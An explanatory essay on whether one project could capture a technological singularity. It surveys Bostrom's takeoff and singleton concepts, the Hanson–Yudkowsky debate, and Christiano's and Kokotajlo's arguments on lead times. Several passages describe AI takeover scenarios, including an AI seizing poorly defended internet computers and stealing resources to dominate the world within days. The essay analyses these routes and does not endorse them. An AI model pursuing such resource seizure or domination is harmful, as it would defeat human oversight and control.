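# Whether one actor could capture a technological singularity, and whether its effects would last

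## What it would mean for a singularity to be captured or short-lived

A technological singularity is a hypothetical transition in which machines pass human ability and technical progress speeds up sharply. Most writing on the subject is about whether it will happen and whether people would survive it. Two narrower questions are whether one project, company or state could use the transition to dominate everyone else, and whether the acceleration and the winner's position would last.

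The earliest known use of "singularity" in this sense is second-hand. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about ever faster technical progress, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Seven years later, the statistician I. J. Good described a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could then design a better one again. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", and his argument for it doesn't depend on who owns the machine. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth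 century, and said it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, popularized the idea of a singularity in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He thought greater-than-human intelligence could come from computers, large networks, close links between people and machines, or biology. Once it arrived, he wrote, "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

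In an intelligence explosion, AI research itself speeds up. AI systems do the research and produce better AI systems, so years of progress fit into months or less. This is narrower than an economic boom, in which output and incomes grow faster across many industries. Cheap energy or good robots might cause a boom without any machine becoming smarter than its makers. An intelligence explosion could run its course inside a few data centres before economic growth statistics changed at all.

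Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essence of a singularity. Without it, he wrote, the world would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He described a future in which hardware stops improving because nobody can automate its design, and people enjoy a golden age that is also the end of progress. The difference between a singularity and such a boom matters a lot for capture, because fast research inside one laboratory can put it far ahead of everyone else, while a boom spread over thousands of firms tends to have many winners.

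AI executives have recently begun using the word "singularity" to describe the present. Harsh Shivam's *AI singularity explained* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke in May 2026 of standing in the "foothills of the singularity", and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both said in July that the world was in it. Jack Clark (2026), introducing a lecture given at the International Monetary Fund's October meeting, wrote in *Import AI 477* that its early stages had evidently begun. Sceptics quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reply that fast progress is not yet a runaway cycle, and the scientist Gary Marcus complains that the executives never defined their term. This dispute does not settle the question of capture, because even if the singularity has begun, we still need to establish who gains from it and for how long.

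### The terms of the argument

*Takeoff* is the period from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the term central to the subject. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he defines takeoff as starting when a machine matches an ordinary adult in general reasoning and ending when it vastly exceeds all of humanity combined. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. How long the takeoff lasts is separate from how soon it starts, so someone can believe that human-level AI is a century away and still expect the rest to happen in a week. Bostrom also separates both of these from how much of the world economy takes part.

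A *decisive strategic advantage* is Bostrom's term for a lead in technology and other relevant areas that is large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. The EA Forum's online reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that technology capable of conquering the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that domination may be a much higher bar than the threat of destruction. A state that could ruin its rivals but could not stop them from ruining it in return would not have a decisive strategic advantage.

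The definition requires only the ability to take control. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo stresses in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) that the holder of such an advantage might be too cautious or too ethical to use it, or might try and fail through bad luck. Taking control therefore involves at least two steps. The leader has to get far enough ahead, and then has to use that advantage successfully.

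If it does, the result may be a *singleton*. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, took the word from set theory, where it means a set with one member, and applied it to a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Two of its powers matter most:

- It can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy.
- It can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

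The idea of a singleton is broader than that of a world government. A democratic world republic would qualify, and so would a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, or a moral code that everyone enforces on everyone else. A singleton can contain any number of people with conflicting aims, as a liberal state does. But a government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach.

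The idea of a singleton is broad enough that one could arise without capture. *Capture* means that one actor gains enough control of the transition to decide what all others may do. States might instead build a singleton together, for example to end arms races, and Bostrom notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars. A captured singleton and a jointly built one can have the same formal structure, but they differ in whether other actors had a say.

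*Diffusion*, the spread of technology from leader to followers by trade, publication, imitation, hiring or theft, works against capture, but it can be very slow. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives the example of China, which kept its monopoly on making silk for over two thousand years. The penalty for revealing the technique was death, and the monopoly lasted until around AD 300, when a Japanese expedition seized some silkworm eggs and four girls who knew the craft. A lead can also vanish without a leak if others make the same discovery. British government cryptographers knew two of the central ideas of public-key cryptography, the basis of much secure communication, by the early 1970s. They kept the ideas secret, but academics found them independently in 1976 and 1978.

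The last term, *lock-in*, means that a state of affairs, such as who rules or which values the rulers enforce, becomes extremely hard to reverse. Lock-in can be good or bad, and it doesn't require a single ruler. Bostrom imagines workers who lose their jobs during a takeoff of a few years and win a guaranteed income by protesting. For that income to last, somebody would have to build support for it into permanent power structures. A constitution that several powers had made practically unamendable would also be lock-in. A singleton might not last, though Bostrom thought one might be "perpetually stable" given good enough surveillance and other means of control.

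### Three claims inside "short-lived"

People who expect a singularity to pass quickly may have any of three things in mind:

- **The acceleration ends soon.** AI research speeds up for a while, then runs short of chips, data or easy ideas, and progress drops back to something like its old pace.
- **The leader's advantage ends soon.** Progress may stay fast, but the followers catch up.
- **The resulting order ends soon.** Somebody does come out on top, and then loses the position to a rebellion, a rival or a botched succession.

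A brief explosion could still give one actor lasting control, as the invented cases below illustrate.

| Case | Acceleration | Leader's advantage | Resulting order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A burst, then a permanent ruler | Six months | Long enough to disable every rival | Permanent |
| A long boom with no ruler | Fifty years | A few months at a time, passing from firm to firm | Many powers throughout |
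| A burst that washes out | Six months | One year | The old balance returns |
| A boom, then a failed empire | Fifty years | Thirty years | Collapses with its second ruler |

The first row is the one people find hard to believe. Suppose that AI research in one laboratory runs at twenty times the normal pace for six months and then stalls. The laboratory has made ten years' worth of ordinary progress. A rival with equally good automated researchers could match that in another six months. A rival without them, working at the ordinary pace, would need most of a decade. The explosion is over in both cases, but in the second the leader has years to use what it gained.

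Capture might take only weeks. Bostrom observes that an agency with a decisive lead could use its technological superiority to prevent others from catching up. This weakens the common reassurance that followers always catch up, which assumes that the leader lets them try. A lead that would otherwise have faded in a year could last if its holder shuts down the competition in the third month.

The long boom in the second row is easier to imagine. If every improvement leaks within months and many firms can use it, a very large and long acceleration may transform the world without anyone getting far enough ahead to capture it and give orders to everyone else.

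### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

The shape of an acceleration's curve partly determines how abrupt it could be and how it would have to end. Two shapes come up repeatedly.

*Exponential* growth has a fixed doubling time. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 2 after one year, 4 after two and 1,024 after ten. It becomes large but remains finite at every date.

*Hyperbolic* growth has a doubling time that shrinks as the quantity grows. Suppose a quantity starts at 1, its first doubling takes 12 months, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The quantity reaches 2 after 12 months, 4 after 18, 8 after 21 and 16 after 22.5. It passes 1,024 about seventeen hours before the end of month 24. Infinitely many doublings fit into those 24 months, because 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … adds up to 24. The formula is N = 24/(24 − t), with t in months, and it divides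 by zero at t = 24. Mathematicians also call such a point a singularity, so "mathematical singularity" here means only the infinite value in the equation.

A simple model of AI improving itself can produce both shapes. In Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a system's intelligence I grows at a rate equal to the design effort going into it ("optimization power") divided by how hard it is to improve ("recalcitrance"). If the system supplies all the effort itself, in proportion to its intelligence, and recalcitrance is a constant k, then dI/dt = I/k and growth is exponential.

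Suppose instead that the system gets easier to improve as it gets smarter, with recalcitrance falling as 1/I. While outsiders supply a steady effort c and the system adds almost nothing, dI/dt = cI. Growth is still exponential, and Bostrom sets the doubling time at 18 months, roughly in line with past progress in hardware and software. Once the system's own effort is significant, the equation becomes dI/dt = (c + I)I. After the crossover, where the system contributes as much as the outsiders, the next doubling takes 7.5 months instead of 18. I reaches a thousand times its crossover value just under 18 months after the crossover, and in the equation it becomes infinite at 18 months.

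Bostrom offers both curves as illustrations, and the second depends heavily on the assumption that improvement keeps getting easier. If improvement gets harder fast enough, the feedback loop fades out. Which of the two to expect is an empirical question. In any case, no real machine becomes infinitely intelligent, because physical limits would slow its improvement if nothing else did so first.

In 1960 the scientist Heinz von Foerster and two students fitted a hyperbola to some two thousand years of population estimates and found that the number of people would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really believe this and was using the equation to get attention. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), the equation did better than many demographic projections in the 1970s and 1980s, before actual growth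 began to fall behind it around 1993. The physicist Victor Yakovenko's *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions* analyses data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and finds that population began to grow hyperbolically around 1700, with the mathematical singularity at about 2030. The pattern therefore lasted nearly three centuries but ended more than thirty years before the predicted singularity.

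A hyperbola fitted to AI progress would presumably break too. But if the curve in Bostrom's example broke just before month 18, the leading system would still be a thousand times more capable than at the start, even though the acceleration had been short-lived.

### Why the answer matters

If a lead of a few months can turn into permanent rule, states have a strong reason to race, and their rivals have a strong reason to sabotage them or demand that everyone pause together. If leads don't last, a developer gives up much less by sharing its results or pausing. Vinge thought competition would defeat any ban, because outlawing superintelligent machines would only ensure that someone else got them first.

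Eight cases bear on which of these worlds is the likelier:

- the debate between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky over whether one small project could outrun the rest of the world;
- the dispute between Bostrom, the AI researcher Paul Christiano and Kokotajlo over how long a lead has to be, given the length of the takeoff;
- models of how long AI-driven software progress could go on accelerating;
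- measurements of how long leads last among AI developers today;
- the possibility that one country outgrows all the others combined;
- a simulation by RAND, an American research organisation, of leads that last and leads that pass;
- the American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, along with a proposal to deter an AI monopoly;
- a scenario in which a ruler uses AI to make a regime permanent.

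## One small project against the world: the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky held their debate in a long series of blog posts in late 2008. Yudkowsky's institute later published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself very quickly.

Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that few developments in history would compare with it. Hanson thought their largest disagreement was over the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put that chance under 1% and believed Yudkowsky put it over 10%. Hanson too expected growth to become extremely fast, but he doubted that one small team would own it.

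### The company that keeps its tools to itself

Hanson opened with an imaginary firm called UberTool. Now and then, toolmakers find a set of tools that are good for improving one another, and UberTool thinks it has found such a set. It plans to sell a few minor patents but keep its main improvements to itself, using them to make its own toolmakers more productive. It would continue until its costs were low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

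The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Though the team had the right idea decades early, it displaced almost nothing, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubted that even a glimpse of modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because good tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users.

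Yudkowsky called the comparison "flabbergasting". Engelbart's tools helped people work, but those people still invented with the same brains. Yudkowsky's argument relied heavily on "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought this was why human brains took over the world and Engelbart didn't.

AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so the loop Engelbart wanted is running, and much more tightly than he could manage. But several firms are running it at once. They buy their chips from outside suppliers and sell access to their models to pay for them, so they are not much like UberTool.

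### Yudkowsky's case for a local explosion

In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky notes that humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA and have broadly similar brain anatomy, yet differ greatly in ability. He takes this as weak evidence that general intelligence has a threshold, where a few last changes turn a passable design into an amazing one. If so, one team might find those changes first.

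Yudkowsky sees the history of life as a search for good designs in which the searcher itself hardly ever changes. Evolution wasn't redesigned by the cats it produced, for example, and scientists invented statistics and computers with much the same brains as the first farmers had. He thinks the few exceptions matter most, such as sexual reproduction, which changed how evolution searches. An AI that could rewrite its own code could improve every part of the searcher.

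He compared the effect with reinvesting interest. If someone holds a bond and spends the returns, the total paid out grows linearly, y = mt. If they buy more bonds with the returns, it grows exponentially, dy/dt = my, as in Bostrom's simpler model. Human researchers had already produced roughly exponential technical progress, so he thought it would be odd if the curve kept its shape once the improving computers did the research. Either the AI would stall because its improvements failed to yield further ones, or the improvements would pile up too fast for people to respond. A smooth takeoff at a human pace would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate.

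Readers of the post reasonably objected that m can take any value, and that nothing in the equation separates slow growth from fast. Yudkowsky answered that human timescales cover only a small part of the range of possible speeds, so an AI's speed would probably fall outside that part. But people build the first versions, so the process starts at a human pace and might stay there for a while.

Yudkowsky also named a path that would count against his view to some degree: programmers with only partial insight build a mind that does many tasks well but can't redesign itself, and it improves fairly smoothly because researchers keep working on it. This describes the language models of the early 2020s fairly well. It fits the models of late 2026 less well, because they do a growing share of AI research themselves.

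Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, recast the question in terms of returns, meaning how much extra mental work an AI gets back from the mental work it puts into improving its own mind. He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to k new ones. With k at 1.0006, the reaction doubled every two minutes, slowly enough to control, because 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough on their own to bring k to 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

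Yudkowsky doesn't claim that minds behave like uranium, but he uses k to sort the possible outcomes:

- With k below 1, the process fizzles. Each further gain in ability takes exponentially more work, and life continues mostly as before.
- With k slightly above 1, growth speeds up across the whole economy, and no single AI contributes more than a tiny fraction of it. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson.
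- With k far above 1, the first AI to get there explodes, provided it can reinvest promptly, by rewriting its software or getting hold of existing computers. It can't afford to wait for new chip factories.

The condition about delay may matter as much as the size of k. Chip factories still take years to build, so a sudden explosion inside one project would have to come mostly from better software.

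In 2008 Yudkowsky thought that extra hardware might also set off rapid self-improvement. He imagined an AI running on a thousand processors and improving so slowly that its planned changes would take fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or finds a legal way to rent a great many. If 10,000 times as much hardware made it only ten times faster, the changes would take five years instead of fifty, and every later improvement would apply to the larger stock of machines.

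This part of the argument is weaker now than it was at the time of the debate. Yudkowsky suspected that a midsize computer cluster, correctly designed, could think far faster than a person, but the leading models have needed enormous numbers of chips and more capital than all but a few firms can raise. A system that already runs on a good part of the world's best hardware can't multiply its hardware by 10,000 by stealing the rest. Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* returns to the older picture of a "brain in a box in a basement" that a small team builds with very little computing power. That would require a way to make machines think with far less computing power than the leading models use.

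Yudkowsky's other trigger looks more plausible now than it did at the time of the debate. He expected the real explosion to begin when an AI could do AI theory as well as human researchers, well enough to rewrite the standard textbook. An AI could reach that threshold without having started out small.

### Why the AI wouldn't need to trade

Even a very fast AI might spread its gains if it had to buy skills from outsiders. One of Yudkowsky's two reasons for expecting little of this trade was that human abilities depend on many specialised parts of the brain working together. He therefore didn't think anyone could build a machine that did biology research and nothing else. Such a machine would be like an economy that could make toasters but not light bulbs. He expected general minds that could learn many jobs, rather than narrow AIs that needed one another.

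His other reason was that AI designs differed too much. In 2008 nobody could buy learned knowledge and plug it into a new system. He allowed that AIs with a common design might share such knowledge, with a fair amount of work. His precedent for a takeover without trade was the origin of life. The first molecule that copied itself could not trade improvements, because nothing else around it was improving.

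Yudkowsky was right about generality. The leading models can each write software, translate, tutor and help with biology, and nobody has to assemble them from separate specialist systems. But he has so far been wrong that differences in design would keep AI systems from sharing what they learn. Nearly all the leading language models descend from the transformer, an architecture that Google researchers published in 2017. Companies routinely sell access to their models, and developers download released models, adapt them, and train new ones on the outputs of old ones. A laboratory can still keep its best model to itself, but only while its security holds and it is willing to forgo sales.

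### Hanson's reply: many small innovations

Hanson's view of innovation comes from economics. In his 2008 IEEE Spectrum essay, *Economics Of The Singularity*, he points out that a tractor or a building can have thousands of parts, so even a spectacular gain in one part usually improves the whole only a little. Most gains come from the people who build and use a thing. The world economy has the most parts and the most users, so it should improve most smoothly.

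Hanson had worked through the same problem for single technologies in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998). If the cost of generating electricity fell almost to zero, the economy would gain little at first, because consumers pay mostly for distribution. The input that improves slowest becomes the bottleneck. An AI project with one excellent component would face the same limit unless it could also improve nearly everything else.

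During the debate, Hanson listed factors that determine how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the others. The gap widens if quality depends on a few crucial choices, if winning once makes it easier to win again, or if a resource is easy to seize and defend. It narrows if competitors copy one another, share standards, or need one another's products, since a supplier gains when its customer does. Yudkowsky agreed with every factor and added others, including that an AI that took over the internet's poorly defended computers might then defend them against other AIs.

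Hanson and Yudkowsky mostly disagreed about which factors would prove stronger, and today's AI industry doesn't settle the question. Developers share methods and suppliers, which helps keep their capabilities similar. But the cost of training limits the number of serious competitors, and if a firm's AI writes its code, each improvement may help the firm make the next.

They debated again in 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first movers of the farming and industrial revolutions did. Hanson's *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011) reports that the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Hanson gave the shift little weight, since contrarians usually gain votes in such debates.

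By then he had narrowed the dispute to how "chunky" the undiscovered insights about thinking are. The local explosion requires a team to find an insight so powerful that its AI then finds the next one faster than all other teams combined. After a few rounds, the AI must also be able to learn the vast number of particular facts and skills it lacks, and within weeks become better at this than the rest of the world. The ordinary advantages of computers over brains, such as speed and editable code, don't favor any one team because every competing AI team has them.

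Hanson also had another explanation for why humans pulled so far ahead of chimpanzees, which was that humans accumulated culture, with the help of language, free hands and wider travel. Culture does little until a species has enough of it, and then a great deal, so a small difference between brains could have had huge results. Chimpanzees gained nothing by coming second because they couldn't copy what humans had learned. This account is at least as good as Yudkowsky's, and it suggests that capture would be harder for an AI project, because rival laboratories are much better at copying one another than chimpanzees were at copying people.

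Hanson thought most successes in AI came when hardware got cheap enough to run old methods with more computing power, and that systems gained more from knowing a lot than from a clever design. Later developments support his view of hardware, since huge increases in computing power account for much of the progress in language models. He also had hopes for Cyc, a database of common sense that people entered mostly by hand, but systems that learn from raw text have far surpassed it. The transformer is evidence against part of each man's view. It was a single architectural idea with very wide uses, much as Yudkowsky expected, but it didn't let its inventors capture anything, because they published it.

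### The comic-book plot

Hanson returned to the subject in his book *The Age of Em*. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces the passage, which describes a scenario where a small team with tiny resources on a global scale finds one big innovation in AI design. The innovation quickly leads to several others and stays secret for long enough. The team's AI then becomes better than the rest of the world put together at some mix of stealing resources and making itself smarter, and it takes over within days to months. Hanson says this looks "suspiciously like a super-villain comic book plot".

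Hanson briefly gives fifteen reasons for doubting it. He argues that high-level design had made only a modest difference in sixty years of AI research, and that better algorithms seemed to follow better hardware. He also argues that most research progress doesn't come from a few geniuses, that most economic progress doesn't come from basic research, and that intelligence isn't vastly more productive in research than in other work. A reader complained under the post that the works Hanson cites are a good deal weaker than his assertions, and Muehlhauser agreed.

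The passage is persuasive about a genius in a basement but less reassuring about the firms that now lead the field. They already have large shares of the world's AI chips and talent, so any one of them would need a much smaller jump to outweigh everyone else than Hanson's tiny team would. If he is right that AI progress needs huge resources, that also helps explain why so few organisations are competing. The jump a firm would need depends on its lead and on the speed of takeoff, which Bostrom compares directly.

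### History as a series of growth modes

Hanson's doubts about small teams go along with startling forecasts for the economy as a whole. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted curves to estimates of world product, the total value of what people produce, over two million years. He found three long stretches of steady exponential growth, each more than a hundred times faster than the one before. His preferred version, from a revision in 2000, gives these figures:

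| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Doublings of world product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | About 2 million BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | More than 9.2 |
| Next (projected) | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | Perhaps within a century | Unknown |

The world economy was doubling about every fifteen years, which seems to conflict with the six-year figure for industry. Hanson argues that growth hadn't reached its full industrial speed because the move from farming to industry was gradual and still under way.

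In the IEEE Spectrum essay he uses rounder doubling times of 250,000 years for foraging, 900 for farming and 15 for industry. Growth became about 250 times faster with farming and 60 times faster again with industry. He projects that after another such jump the economy would double in a week to a month. Dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives about three weeks and three months. His shorter range makes more sense if one starts from the six-year figure in the earlier paper.

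A hyperbola, the shape von Foerster fitted to population, has an average error of 10% on the same data, against 1.7% for Hanson's three modes, and it reaches infinity in 2004. But Hanson's model has more parameters to adjust, which makes a good fit easier. *A note on historical economic growth*, from the blog Cold Takes, accepts that growth since the Industrial Revolution has been by far the fastest, but adds that continuous acceleration could explain this just as well as a new mode could.

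Yudkowsky objected that the series leaves out the causes of growth. People with ordinary human brains produced all the past growth in the table, so it may be a poor guide to an economy in which something else does the thinking. Hanson conceded a good deal, giving a chance of between a quarter and a half that the series wouldn't continue roughly as before. The data include only two transitions between human economies, so his remaining confidence in the series seems about as high as they can justify, and possibly too high.

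People also shared the gains more widely with each transition. The arrival of humans was very unequal, since every rival subspecies died out and even the Neanderthals left only a few percent of our DNA. The gains from farming were spread more evenly, because many foragers took it up or had children with farmers. Those from industry were spread more evenly still. The English cities where it began did better than average, but nearby Europe shared much of the gain and the rest of the world some of it. Hanson attributes the trend mainly to latecomers getting better at copying and to specialised producers needing one another.

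If the trend held, the next transition would be the hardest yet to capture. Hanson doesn't expect it to hold.

### An era that might last a year or two

Hanson guessed that the first machines able to replace human workers would be emulations, or "ems", which are computer models of particular human brains made by scanning those brains in fine detail. An employer could copy a good worker as easily as a file. In MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, most ems are copies of the best few hundred humans. Their population grows so fast that wages barely cover the cost of running them. Ordinary people have to retire, though as a group they are rich and quickly get richer.

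This transition would be very unequal, with copies of a few hundred people doing nearly all the work. But it wouldn't be capture, because no single em or owner would be in control.

Hanson thinks the whole em era might be over in a year or two. His *A Post-Em-Era Hint* adds that typical ems might experience millennia in that time, because they run at about a thousand times human speed. The estimate also fits his growth modes. Foraging and farming each lasted between seven and nine doublings, and an economy that doubles every month would complete nine in nine months. His *Researcher Returns Diminish* argues for a longer era, because an em economy can also grow by making more ems. Ten steps of innovation might then accompany twenty doublings, which at one a month would still take under two years.

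Calling this era "short-lived" can mislead. It ends quickly because everything in it happens quickly, and Hanson says he doesn't know what would come next. Nothing in his account suggests that growth would fall back to its old pace or that retired humans would return to work. A one-month lead, which sounds trivial to a human regulator, would also give an em working at the usual speed, about a thousand times human speed, about eighty-three years of subjective time to use it.

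Machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain scanning. The blog post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* concludes that this probably makes Hanson's position less relevant than it was in 2008. It does weaken his prediction about who the workers would be, but his growth forecast needs only cheap machines that can do most mental tasks as well as people, however they are built. Christiano has since taken over arguing for gradual change. In 2018 he revisited some of Hanson's arguments and added new ones.

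## Lead time against takeoff time: Bostrom, Christiano and Kokotajlo

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom tests whether one actor could capture a singularity by comparing the length of the takeoff with the leader's *lead time*, which is how many months or years ago the leader reached its nearest follower's current level. This test doesn't require taking a side in Hanson and Yudkowsky's disagreement about whether one team could find an insight big enough to get ahead of everyone else.

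If the takeoff is shorter than the lead time, the leader finishes before the follower starts. Bostrom thinks this is almost certain in a fast takeoff, a category he extends here to include weeks as well as days. In a slow takeoff, lasting decades, several projects would probably advance together, with none ever far enough ahead to dominate the others. A moderate takeoff, lasting months or years, could have either outcome.

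### How far apart rivals usually are

To get a sense of normal lead times, Bostrom looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both considered strategically important. His figures are very approximate.

| Technology | Leader, by Bostrom's dates | Lead over nearest rival |
|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States | 36 months |
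| Satellite launch | Soviet Union | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | United States | 4 months |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States | 60 months |

All six leads are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one, so they fit Bostrom's sorting at those extremes. They are less useful for takeoffs of intermediate length, because a one-year takeoff would be shorter than three of the leads and longer than the other three.

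The sample may also be a poor match for AI, since all six projects needed a lot of new physical equipment. Bostrom thought large software projects might be a closer analogy. But software comes out in small instalments, and competing products rarely do quite the same things, so it's hard to say when one project caught up with another.

The followers in these races had help from spies and published research, and they knew the goal was achievable because someone had already achieved it. Bostrom compares imitation to a headwind that slows the leading cyclist while the others shelter behind. A cyclist who drops too far back loses the shelter, and a laggard may likewise no longer understand the leader's advances or may lack the technology to use them. Bostrom adds that an AI system has no disgruntled employees for a competitor to hire or bribe. The companies that build AI do have such employees,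 so this advantage would matter mainly once the AI was doing most of the work.

Two projects can also be in takeoff at the same time and end up with very unequal capabilities. Bostrom compares them to two cyclists climbing a steep hill, where the gap widens once the leader passes the top and starts down. In his example, the takeoff lasts a year and the leader has a six-month lead. The AI takes nine months to reach the crossover, after which it contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. When the leader gets there at month 12, the follower is only six months into its own takeoff and still three months short of the crossover.

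Bostrom thinks this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, even though the takeoff lasts twice as long as the lead. His simple comparison of durations therefore overstates followers' chances of catching up.

### Christiano's case for a crowded takeoff

*Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, includes an early reply by Christiano. Christiano wrote that new technologies usually spread around the world, or in wartime around one side, rather than letting a small group dominate. A small group with better technology still does research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless its technology is good enough to make up for its size. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world.

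A member of the group objected that the team wouldn't have to outproduce the world if it could overpower the world's armies, or if it was good enough at stealing. Christiano answered that a 1,000-fold jump would still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought that governments were more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets than to let the firm seize theirs. The size of the jump needed depends heavily on the starting budget. A firm that spends $100 billion a year would need a hundredfold jump to match Christiano's small team after a 10,000-fold jump.

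He did agree with Bostrom that a very fast change in capabilities could lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world, but he didn't expect such a change.

Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that whoever built the first extremely capable AI would face competitors who already had something nearly as good. A slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse version of that AI first. That version would already transform the world, with economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great as the better AI would bring.

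Christiano calls this a slow takeoff, a term Bostrom uses for one lasting decades or centuries. AI Impacts, an AI forecasting research group, gives Christiano's definition as world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown. The whole sequence might take less than ten years, so Bostrom could class it as moderate. The two men differ mostly over how much AI everyone else will have by the time the leader reaches superintelligence.

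Grace points out that even overwhelmingly capable AI might not capture anything. The copies of one system could together be more capable than the rest of humanity, but if the maker sells the system widely, the copies will work for many different customers.

### Thirty years of progress in three

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted Christiano's gradual takeoff for the sake of argument and tried to show that one actor could still capture the singularity. He started from Christiano's description of the future as "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". Even under that assumption, he put the chance that a single project or AI would become able to take over the world at 30% or more.

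He began with military history, arguing that in the industrial era a country with a 30-year lead over the rest of the world could probably have conquered it. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he thought the Germany of 1939 could have beaten the entire world of about 1910. No country ever got that far ahead, so the great powers kept one another in check. But 30 years' worth of progress takes only three years if progress runs ten times faster, and under four months if it runs a hundred times faster, and leads of that length are fairly common.

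The historical premise is weaker than it looks. An army from 1939 would need more fuel and steel than the industry of 1910 could supply. Better weapons also don't guarantee control of a country. The Taliban fought the American invasion of 2001 largely with weapons from the Soviet war of the 1980s, and they were back in power twenty years later.

Kokotajlo also had to explain how one project could get far ahead without doing more research than all the others combined. In his toy model, each project chooses whether to publish or hoard each innovation, and can use its private innovations plus all the public ones. The project with the biggest private hoard therefore has the most innovations to use, even if the others together discover far more. If having more innovations speeds up research, that project's hoard will also grow fastest.

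Kokotajlo thought a project could keep this up for several years. Leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, so he didn't expect them to speed up ten or a hundred times along with research. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project and still took four more years to build a bomb. Money didn't seem to be an obstacle either, since DeepMind was then losing its parent company something like a billion dollars a year. England had tried and failed to stop its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but he thought a whole economy leaks much more than an AI project does.

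He expected the followers to find it difficult to pool their research against the leader, because AI progress depended more than a trading economy does on a few talented people talking face to face. If they succeeded, their coalition would be another project that might gain the decisive advantage itself.

In the scenario he found plausible, the leading companies stop sharing their work. Leaks, spying and sales cut the front-runner's lead from a year to six months, which he equated with 15 to 150 years of progress in the industrial era. That range looks like a mistake, because at 10 to 100 times the industrial-era pace, six months equals 5 to 50 years. The lead would reach his 30-year threshold only if progress were at least 60 times faster.

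### The step Kokotajlo withdrew

Kokotajlo promised an improved version of the post but never finished it, because while answering his critics he found that he had "made a big mistake" in the argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he withdrew the claim that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would have a reasonable chance of lasting for a few years of takeoff.

He confused a lead in hoarded ideas with a lead in clock time. A project might be ahead by 90 hoarded ideas, or by three years, meaning that its rival will take three years to have access to as many ideas as the leader has now. If everyone innovates ten times faster, a lead of the same number of years requires ten times as many hoarded ideas. A given lead in ideas therefore amounts to less clock time as progress speeds up, even if nobody leaks or steals anything.

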